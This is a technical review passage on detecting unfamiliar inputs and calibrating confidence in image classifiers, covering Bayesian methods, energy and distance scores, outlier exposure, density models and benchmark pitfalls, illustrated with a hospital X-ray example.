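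| Test images | Confidence, ordinary network | AUROC | Confidence, noise-trained network | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.95 | – | 0.95 | – |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The training worked well on noise and house numbers but made no useful difference on CIFAR-100 and classroom images, which are colour photographs of everyday things, much like the training images.

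### Ambiguous data and missing knowledge

A model can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. For example, a faint shadow on an X-ray might be a tumour or a blood vessel, and training on more X-rays would not show which it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, such as a disease missing from its training set, and more data would reduce it.

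Softmax confidence comes from a single set of weights (the numbers a network learns in training), as if those weights were certainly right. Many other settings might fit the training films equally well and disagree about an unfamiliar one. Bayesian methods take this into account by averaging the predictions over the plausible weights θ, given the training data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

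This integral is too hard to compute exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. A deep ensemble trains several networks, often five, from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. If all five give a film a 50% chance of being abnormal, the film is probably ambiguous. If they give 98%, 3%, 95%, 10% and 44%, the average is also 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Monte Carlo dropout also produces a spread of predictions, but does so by running one network repeatedly.

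Neither method guarantees disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. In the one-dimensional example, the gap between the logits grows with a slope of 1. If five networks had slopes between 0.8 and 1.2, all of them would be more than 99.9% confident at x = 10, and so would their average.

### What a Bayesian last layer guarantees

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough to limit confidence far from the data. They keep the rest of the network fixed, so that it turns each input into a list of features φ. The last layer's weights get a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. For two labels, the gap between the logits is then approximately

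z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

and the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−|z|)). Far from the data, the top of the fraction grows in proportion to the distance, but so does the bottom. The value of |z| therefore can't exceed ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, meaning the variance in the direction where the weights are least uncertain.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the slope has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

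| x | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 70% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 92% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 83% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 83% |

The confidence levels off because about 16% of the plausible slopes are negative and favour the other label, however large x becomes.

The method takes little compute and can be added to a trained network. Fitting it to a CIFAR-10 network took 23 seconds. On noise images scaled up by a factor of 2,000, it cut that network's average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%.

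The guarantee covers only tasks with two labels. On handwritten digit recognition, which has ten, the network was still 99.9% confident on the scaled-up noise. The limit on confidence also depends on the spread of the weights. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.5 instead of 1, confidence would level off at 96%, which is above many thresholds. Widening the spread lowers the limit but also makes the model less confident on familiar inputs.

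For a hospital, the bigger problem is unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data. The formula depends on the input only through its features φ, so if a film of a new disease produces the same features as a healthy chest, it gets the same confidence. The experiments fit this. The Bayesian last layer raised the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images only from 0.958 to 0.964, and for indoor and outdoor scenes from 0.919 to 0.927. It considerably lowered the confidence on these unfamiliar images, but it also lowered it on familiar ones, so the ranking barely improved.

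### Tests under increasing shift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested on a large scale how such methods perform as inputs move away from the training data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that recalibrating an already trained model was not enough under shift, while ensembles stayed calibrated. The 2019 study covered classification with artificially corrupted data.

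*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) reports a similar test of 12 methods on seven datasets, using models that predict a quantity, such as the strength of concrete. Each method was tuned only on data from the original conditions and had to give an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time.

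They tested every method at three levels. The first used new cases from the same conditions as the training data. The second, a soft shift, used cases skewed towards one end of a physical variable but still overlapping the training data. The third, a hard shift, used conditions with little or no precedent in the training data, such as older concrete, a power plant in hotter weather or an engine with a new type of fault. For five of the methods, the table shows the set coverage, which here is the share of intervals that contained the true value.

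| Method | Same conditions | Soft shift | Hard shift | Interval width under hard shift (share of the full range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| NGBoost (decision trees) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

For the 11 methods that always gave an interval, average set coverage under hard shift ranged from 0.40 to 0.75. The twelfth method could decline to answer and did so on 85% of the hard-shift cases.

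The methods failed in different ways. A decision tree predicts a constant beyond the edge of its training data. For buildings with more glass than any in the training set, two tree-based methods predicted a heating load of 22.8 units, the value learned from the most glazed training buildings. The true average was 25.4. Gaussian processes, which become less certain with distance from the data, did better, partly because their intervals were very wide. On one dataset, with default settings, the intervals contained every true value but were twice as wide as the whole range of possible answers.

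The deep ensemble lost its calibration, producing intervals that were too narrow. It kept much of its ranking, since the intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger (the median rank correlation was 0.65). A trigger that rejects the widest 20% of intervals could therefore still be useful, but one that rejects intervals above a fixed width, chosen on the old data, would accept too many bad predictions.

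Tuning didn't solve the problem. Settings that improved results on the original data also tended to improve them under soft shift, but there was almost no correlation (0.04) under hard shift.

### Large pretrained vision models

Pretraining on huge image collections has changed the pattern of overconfidence in newer image models. Hekler and colleagues compared three recent models with three older ones on ImageNet and found that the recent models were underconfident on familiar photographs. As the researchers corrupted the images more heavily, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which made the older models even more overconfident but brought the recent ones closer to calibration. Temperature scaling then made calibration worse in some cases. For EVA, one of the recent models, it raised the ECE by 0.034 at the highest level of corruption because it corrected for underconfidence that was no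 longer there.

This advantage did not carry over to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, calibration got worse as accuracy fell, for both recent and older designs. They suggest that the robustness on ImageNet came from pretraining on vast amounts of similar data.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, give more encouraging results for real shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including chest X-rays with changes in scanner and patient population. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and ensembles were better than single models. Adapting several pretrained models, applying temperature scaling to each and then averaging them worked best.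 For single models, adding some unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data helped, even on medical tasks. But methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar images.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested abstention directly. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, most pretrained on satellite images or ordinary photographs. Average accuracy on clean satellite images was 84%. It fell to 34% under moderate artificial cloud and 15% under the heaviest, and nearly all the models became overconfident.

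The usual remedies did little to improve calibration. Under moderate cloud, the satellite-trained models still had an ECE of 0.40 after temperature scaling. Ensembles helped somewhat, but their members shared the same encoder, which probably limited how much their predictions could differ. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

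Lehmann and colleagues also found that the benefit of rejecting the least confident 10% of images shrank towards zero as the corruption increased. Some of this decline would occur even with a perfect ranking, because a model that is right on only 34% of images can reach at most 38% accuracy by rejecting a tenth of them. Stronger evidence that confidence became worse at ranking the images is that the area between the actual risk-coverage curve and the ideal one grew from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under moderate cloud. The encoders' internal features changed as the cloud thickened, and the researchers suggest that abstention could rely on those features instead of the model's confidence.

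## How novelty detectors score an input

Engineers can add most novelty detectors to a finished classifier without retraining it. These detectors compute their scores from the classifier's logits, its internal features (the numbers that the last layer turns into logits), or both.

Suppose the X-ray classifier receives two films. For an ordinary chest film, it outputs logits of 4 for "normal" and 1 for "abnormal". For a knee film, it outputs 1 and −2. These made-up numbers show how scores can disagree about the same input.

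### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score is the largest softmax probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used it to detect both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. It doesn't help in the example, because the gap between the logits is 3 for both films, so both get a confidence of 95%.

The maximum logit, which is 4 for the chest and 1 for the knee, keeps the information that softmax discards. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, note that the two scores often perform alike on small benchmarks, but the maximum logit can do much better when there are many labels, as in ImageNet.

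The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

and flag inputs whose negative energy, −E(x), is low. For the chest film this is log(e⁴ + e¹) = 4.05, and for the knee it is log(e¹ + e⁻²) = 1.05. The log of the softmax confidence equals the largest logit minus the negative energy, which is −0.05 for both films. The subtraction removes the overall level of the logits, and that level was the only difference between them.

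Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and compared its scores for a CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. On six sets of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to keep 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the network accepted an average of 51% of the unfamiliar images using the softmax score and 33% using energy. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 with softmax to 0.919 with energy, and it fell on the texture and house-number sets.

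They argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, so that energy tracks how probable an input is. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding 10 to both of a film's logits changes its energy but not the loss. Energy can also fail far from the data, for the same reason that confidence does. In the earlier one-dimensional network with logits 2x and x, the negative energy is 2.3 at the edge of the training data (x = 1) and 20 at x = 10, so the distant input looks far more familiar.

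Some labels also get larger logits than others on all familiar inputs, regardless of what a particular image shows. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each label's average logit before computing the energy.

### Distances between features

Other detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis score computes the average features μ of each label's training films and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. For an input with features a, the score is

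max over labels of −(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

The matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where training films vary little. Suppose the classifier has two features. Normal films average (0, 0), abnormal films average (10, 0), and the standard deviation is 2 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. The chest film has features (3, 0), so its squared distance from the normal average is (3/2)² = 2.25. The knee film has features (2, 2), so its squared distance is (2/2)² + (2/0.5)² = 17. The knee film would be slightly closer than the chest film by ordinary distance, at 2.8 against 3.0.

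A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of many training films and scores a new film by the distance from its features to the k-th closest stored set. It doesn't assume that each label's films cluster around a single average, but the engineer has to choose k and keep the stored features available.

ViM combines features with logits. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary, then measures the part of the new input's features that lies outside them. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the score as

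−α · (length of the part outside) − E(x)

where α sets the weight of the feature term. In the example the main direction is the first feature, so the part outside has length 0 for the chest and 2 for the knee. The table uses α = 1.

| Score (higher means more familiar) | Chest film | Knee film |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Maximum logit | 4 | 1 |
| Negative energy | 4.05 | 1.05 |
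| Mahalanobis | −2.25 | −17 |
| ViM | 4.05 | −0.95 |

### Training with example outliers

If engineers can retrain the classifier, they can show it examples of what to reject. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a collection of unrelated images to the training data and taught the network to spread its probability evenly over the labels for them. The network minimises

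average of −log p(correct label) on familiar images + λ · average of −(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ on outliers

where K is the number of labels and λ was 0.5 for images. A knee film with probabilities of 95% and 5% adds 1.55 to the second average. The lowest possible value is 0.69, at 50% each.

The networks were tested on kinds of outliers that were not in their training data. Each image's score was its largest softmax probability. The table shows how many familiar images were wrongly flagged as outliers when the threshold was set to catch 95% of the outliers.

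| Familiar images | False alarms, ordinary training | False alarms, outlier exposure | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |

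The house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers, but it could also detect quite different outliers, including emojis and letters from street signs. Variety in the training outliers seems to matter, because when Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before.

Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to energy, penalising high energy on familiar images and low energy on outliers. At a threshold that kept 95% of familiar images, their CIFAR-10 network accepted 3.3% of unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this energy training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the familiar training images from the training outliers, so the choice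 of outliers matters a great deal. A chest X-ray classifier trained with films of hands and feet as outliers learns to distinguish chests from limbs, which may not help it detect a new lung disease.

### Scores from vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP turns images and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture of a dog ends up close to the words "a photo of a dog". It can classify an image by comparing it with the name of each label. The comparison computes the cosine similarity s, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and converts it to exp(s/τ), where τ is often 0.01. MCM divides each of these values by their sum, which completes a softmax, and uses the largest resulting probability as its score.

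MCM has the same weakness as softmax confidence. Suppose a knee film has a similarity of 0.25 to "normal chest X-ray" and 0.22 to "abnormal chest X-ray". Its MCM score is 95%, although neither description fits well. NegLabel adds a list of things that the image should not be, and computes

(sum over label names) / (sum over label names + sum over negative names)

If the list includes "knee X-ray" and the film's similarity to it is 0.30, the score drops to 0.7%. If the closest negative name is instead "hand X-ray", with a similarity of 0.24, the score is 74% and the detector may accept the film.

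In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured how much the list matters. They found 655 images in ImageNet's validation set that fit none of its 1,000 labels. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which annotators had labelled as an electric ray. These images look so much like ImageNet's familiar classes that every detector performed poorly on them. The table shows the average share of unfamiliar images that eight vision-language models accepted when they kept 95% of the familiar ones.

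| Negative names | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|
| None (best score based on label names) | 77.8% |
| 5,000 words from a general dictionary | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the labels, written by a language model | 58.6% |
| The true names of the unfamiliar objects | 13.8% |

The last row shows that the models' image features contain most of the necessary information, and that the list of names limits detection. The detector in that row isn't usable in practice, because nobody has the true names in advance.

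All of these scores describe the whole image, so a small local difference can get lost. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares an object's parts, and how they fit together, with those of the known labels. On a test with fine-grained differences, this method accepted about 55% fewer unfamiliar images.

### Density models and their failure

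A more direct approach is to train a separate model to estimate the probability density p(x) of each image, and to flag images with a low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a density model, on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photos of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher density.

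| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |

The model gave the house numbers a higher density than its own CIFAR-10 training images. Across each image's 3,072 dimensions, the average advantage over the CIFAR-10 test images was about 3,300 bits, or a factor of 2³³⁰⁰. Two other types of density model also gave the house numbers a higher density. When a model was trained on house numbers instead, it gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density.

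A follow-up by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that models can assign high density to out-of-distribution inputs because the regions of highest density can lie outside the typical set, where nearly all samples fall. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but real sequences nearly always have about 600 heads because there are vastly more of them. The sequences with about 600 heads make up the typical set. Likewise, the density of a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 units away from it. A density model of clothing images gave its highest density to an all-black image, which it never generated.

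They therefore flag inputs whose density is unusually low or unusually high. For a batch of inputs, the test computes

|average of −log p(x) − H|

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data, and flags the batch if the result exceeds a threshold set on held-out familiar data. In the table above, the house numbers are about 1.0 bit per dimension from the training average and the CIFAR-10 test images only 0.08. The test solved several of the cases where density alone had failed, but for the same pair of datasets its success varied greatly between density models. It can also miss unfamiliar inputs whose densities happen to match those of the training data.

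*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that even a perfect density model doesn't settle which inputs are anomalies, because density depends on how the data are written down. Suppose a film's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that bright films are more common. Recording x² or x⁴ instead would keep the same information but change the density, because these scales squeeze some values together and spread others apart.

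| Recorded quantity | Density of a dark film (x = 0.1) | Density of a bright film (x = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

The dark film looks anomalous on the first scale, neither film does on the second, and the bright film does on the third. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of scale can give any set of inputs any densities, and that the typicality test has the same problem. On the x² scale, every film has a density of 1, so every film is typical.

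Some ways of recording an image are arguably more sensible than others. Le Lan and Dinh accept that prior knowledge is needed and want designers to state it openly. But then whether an input counts as novel depends on the designer's choice of representation as well as on the data. Feature distances also depend on the representation, which the classifier learns in training.

### How researchers compare detectors

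Many comparisons use OpenOOD, a shared framework that supplies trained classifiers and fixed sets of unfamiliar images, grouped by whether they are near to or far from the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 images are near and images of house numbers are far, for example. Researchers usually report the AUROC and the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate (FPR@95).

Papers define FPR@95 in two ways. Most recent work, including that of Rozumnyi and colleagues, treats familiar images as the positive cases. The threshold is set to accept 95% of them, and FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector also accepts. Hendrycks and colleagues treat unfamiliar images as the positive cases, so their threshold is set to flag 95% of those, and FPR@95 is the share of familiar images that the detector also flags. An FPR@95 of 10% can therefore mean that the detector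 missed 10% of unfamiliar images or that it wrongly flagged 10% of familiar ones. The AUROC is the same under both definitions.

A good AUROC can also accompany poor results at a strict threshold. For a strong classifier, Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best of 21 detectors on each measure. On their 655 images, the best AUROC was 0.842, but the best detector at the strict threshold still missed 65% of the unfamiliar images. On another test set, the best AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.833, but the lowest miss rate was only 48%.

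### The best detector depends on the classifier

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. No detector was best for every network. The pairing of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either factor did alone. Only the type of unfamiliar image explained more, at 34%.

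The detectors' average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and then fell slightly. Some of the methods that raise accuracy further, such as training on blends of two images, also make the features and logits of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. The SCALE detector, which amplifies features before computing the energy, had the best average rank but did much worse with some training methods. Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or other feature statistics for classifiers trained in unusual ways, because these scores were more stable.

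Changing the network design can cause a much larger failure. Guglielmo and Masana tested ASH-S, which keeps only the largest features, multiplies them by eʳ and computes the energy, where r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of those kept. Its AUROC was 0.897 on ResNet-50 but 0.227 on a vision transformer, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. ResNet-50's features are never negative, so r is at least 1 and the multiplication amplifies the kept features. A transformer's features can be negative. If they are 4, 3 and −9 and ASH-S keeps the first two, r is −2/7 and the multiplication shrinks them instead. Their own method, which replaces the sorted features with the average values for familiar images, scored 0.866 on ResNet-50 and 0.815 on the transformer.

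Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on convolutional networks (the older design, which includes ResNet-50) and vision transformers. On convolutional networks, energy and maximum logit did best for near shifts, while scores based on the geometry of the features did better as the shift grew. On transformers, the best scores were mostly those like ViM, which measure the part of an input's features that lies outside the main feature directions.

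They then tried to predict good detectors from the geometry of a classifier's features on its training data, such as how tightly each label's features cluster. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional design and applied it to another, where it shortlisted about 8 of the 22 detectors. Using the best detector on the shortlist instead of the best single fixed choice cut the shortfall from the best overall by 55% to 80%. Part of that gain comes from having about eight detectors to choose from. For near shifts, the average shortfall was 2.08 points for the best fixed choice, 1.46 for a random shortlist of the same size and 0.93 for the predictor's shortlist. On vision transformers, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist.

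Even for a single classifier, the best detector depends on which unfamiliar images it is tested on. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, seven different detectors came first on at least one of 15 test sets. The condition of the familiar images also matters. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied heavy noise, blur and other corruption to both familiar and unfamiliar images. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and ViM scores fell to an AUROC of about 0.5, because they measure distance from clean training data. Lee and colleagues' method instead keeps running averages of the features of apparently familiar and apparently unfamiliar inputs, and scores each new input by which average it is closer to. This raised the AUROC by at least 9 points, but half of the inputs in the main tests were unfamiliar, which would be very unusual in most live systems.

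A hospital therefore has to test detectors on its own classifier instead of just picking the winner of a published comparison. The test uses unfamiliar films that the hospital hopes resemble the ones it will receive.

### Rare inputs and false alarms

As in the earlier example of one non-chest film in 1,000, false alarms far outnumber correct ones when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs a day, of which 0.1% are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these while raising a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Its 5,090 daily alarms include 95 correct ones and 4,995 false ones, so about one in 54 is correct. In general, if π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, the share of alarms that are correct is

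π · (detection rate) / [π · (detection rate) + (1 − π) · (false-alarm rate)]

The usual version of FPR@95 doesn't show this problem because its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. Every detector would raise 4,995 false alarms a day at that setting, however good its published score. Because familiar inputs are so common, lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last few unfamiliar inputs.

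| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

In the outlier-exposure results above, only the house-number classifier reached a false-alarm rate of 0.1% while catching 95% of outliers. The CIFAR-10 classifier's rate of 9.5% would mean about 9,500 false alarms a day. With most detectors, an engineer who wants a rate as low as 0.1% has to accept more missed outliers.

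How much the false alarms matter depends on the backup. Handing over 5,090 inputs lowers coverage by only about 5 percentage points, and a larger model could probably recheck them all. Human reviewers may not have the time, and they may stop taking alarms seriously when 53 out of 54 are false.

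## Shifts that detectors miss and the limits of detection

A detector that scores a classifier's output or features can only use what the classifier has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al.) argues that this makes the approach unsound. A network trained to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from either. If a dog shares some of the features the network uses to recognise trucks, the network confidently labels it a truck. Better scoring methods and larger models may reduce such errors on a particular test, but they do not remove the cause.

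### Features that overlap

Li and colleagues trained a small network on three of CIFAR-10's ten categories: airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the network's features for them overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Fur, which dogs also have, is enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck. Likewise, a classifier trained to tell clear lungs from pneumonia may have learned nothing that separates pneumonia from a new disease that also clouds the lungs.

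To see how often this happens in larger models, Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet with several sets of unfamiliar images. For each network and image set, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. A real detector can't be built this way because its designers don't have the unfamiliar images in advance. If even the oracle confuses the two groups, the features probably don't contain the information needed to separate them. They therefore treat 1 minus the oracle's AUROC as error that no feature-based detector can avoid. This is only an estimate, since a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one can't. On the harder sets, the oracle could not cleanly separate the groups.

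### Features that don't matter

Even when the features contain the information needed to detect a shift, a detector may miss it by not singling out the relevant ones. Suppose a classifier has 100 independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A film of a new disease is unusual in only one of them, where it lies 3 standard deviations from the average. The squared Mahalanobis distance of familiar films averages 100 and typically varies by about 14, so the 9 added by the new disease is too small to stand out. If the detector used only the relevant feature, the squared distance would be about 9 or 10, compared with an average of 1 for familiar films.

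Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the feature directions that worked best for each set of unfamiliar images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best directions for one set made the score worse on others, so a designer would have to know in advance which shift to expect.

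### Unsure about the label

Scores based on the classifier's output can also fail because a model can be unsure which label fits a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs show several labelled objects, and output-based scores separated these from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On pictures of striped textures, which the models often labelled confidently, output-based scores did no better than chance.

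Across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar images, detectors using the largest softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of these images at a threshold that kept 95% of familiar ones. Language models can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues tested a model trained on a wide range of genres to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With every output-based score they used, it accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs taken from image captions.

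### Why the usual remedies fall short

Ensembles and Bayesian methods are meant to measure what a model hasn't learned. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as common. They trained a classifier with a Bayesian last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar ones, until it was little better than an ordinary network. The objection is weaker when the method covers the whole network rather than just the last layer. Networks trained on unlimited chest films would agree about chest films but could still disagree about knee films.

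Larger models learn more varied features, though slowly. The largest one in the study, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% unavoidable error on ImageNet-OOD, a set of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Pretraining can also make detectors look better than they are. The ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that many strong models are pretrained on. AUROC rose sharply for models that had trained on this collection, but their accuracy on familiar images hardly changed.

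Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new objects but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on corrupted images and on pictures of the same categories from other sources. A hospital that used it could end up with a classifier that is less accurate on images from a new X-ray machine.

Adding an "anything else" label has similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar categories.

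A separate density model doesn't solve the problem either, because detection depends on how probable an input is under the new distribution as well as the old one. Suppose familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. A wrong model, centred far below 0, assigns higher anomaly scores to higher values and has an AUROC of 0.92, because the unfamiliar inputs happen to lie above 0. That can't be learned from the familiar data.

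### Results on cleaned test sets

Detector builders can reply that a detector doesn't need to catch every shift to be useful, and that their results have improved. Some earlier failures also came from mistakes in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents that scored an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, a category that was supposed to be unfamiliar. The classifier had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC was 0.911.

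Popular image tests had the opposite fault. Some of their "unfamiliar" images showed familiar objects, so a detector lost points for correctly accepting them. Two newer sets, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, were inspected image by image to remove such cases. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that detectors accepted when they kept 95% of ImageNet images. SSB-hard contains objects similar to ImageNet's, but nobody has cleaned the full set. The iNaturalist set contains plants and is a far shift. The first four rows come from *Sparsity as a Key* (2026), which used Swin-T, a small vision transformer. The last row comes from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who used EVA02-L, a much larger one. GEN is another score computed from the classifier's output.

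| Classifier and detector | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near, cleaned) | iNaturalist (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T, energy | 87.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% |
| Swin-T, nearest neighbour | 85.1% | 58.1% | 31.2% |
| Swin-T, Mahalanobis | 83.7% | 53.6% | 21.9% |
| Swin-T, GEN | 79.4% | 48.1% | 20.5% |
| EVA02-L, best of 21 detectors | 33.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |

The larger model does far better, but near shifts remain much harder than far ones. On ImageNet-OOD, the best detector for EVA02-L accepted 18.8% of the images. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best detector separately for each test set, which a hospital can't do for images it hasn't received. EVA02-L had also been trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images.

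Researchers are also trying to make better use of the features. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a signal from a subspace (a limited set of directions) to existing detectors. Adding it to the GEN detector cut the share of NINCO images accepted from 50.7% to 42.7%.

In the earlier test in which Rozumnyi and colleagues gave vision-language models the true names of the unfamiliar objects, the best model accepted only 6.0% of the images. This result counters the complaint about overlapping features, at least for those images, but supports the complaint about irrelevant features, because the detector needed the objects' names. Balachandran found the same pattern after correcting the test. In 19 settings, a linear classifier with labelled examples of the unfamiliar data had AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

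### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that an unfamiliar feature can be harder to detect the less it resembles the training data, contrary to the usual expectation. The name comes from an experiment in which many people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

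The study tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. For its main test, the researchers trained a classifier to label skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without pen marks or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors could flag photographs that had them. They sorted the marks and charts by how closely their colour matched the reddish-brown of a typical lesion. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

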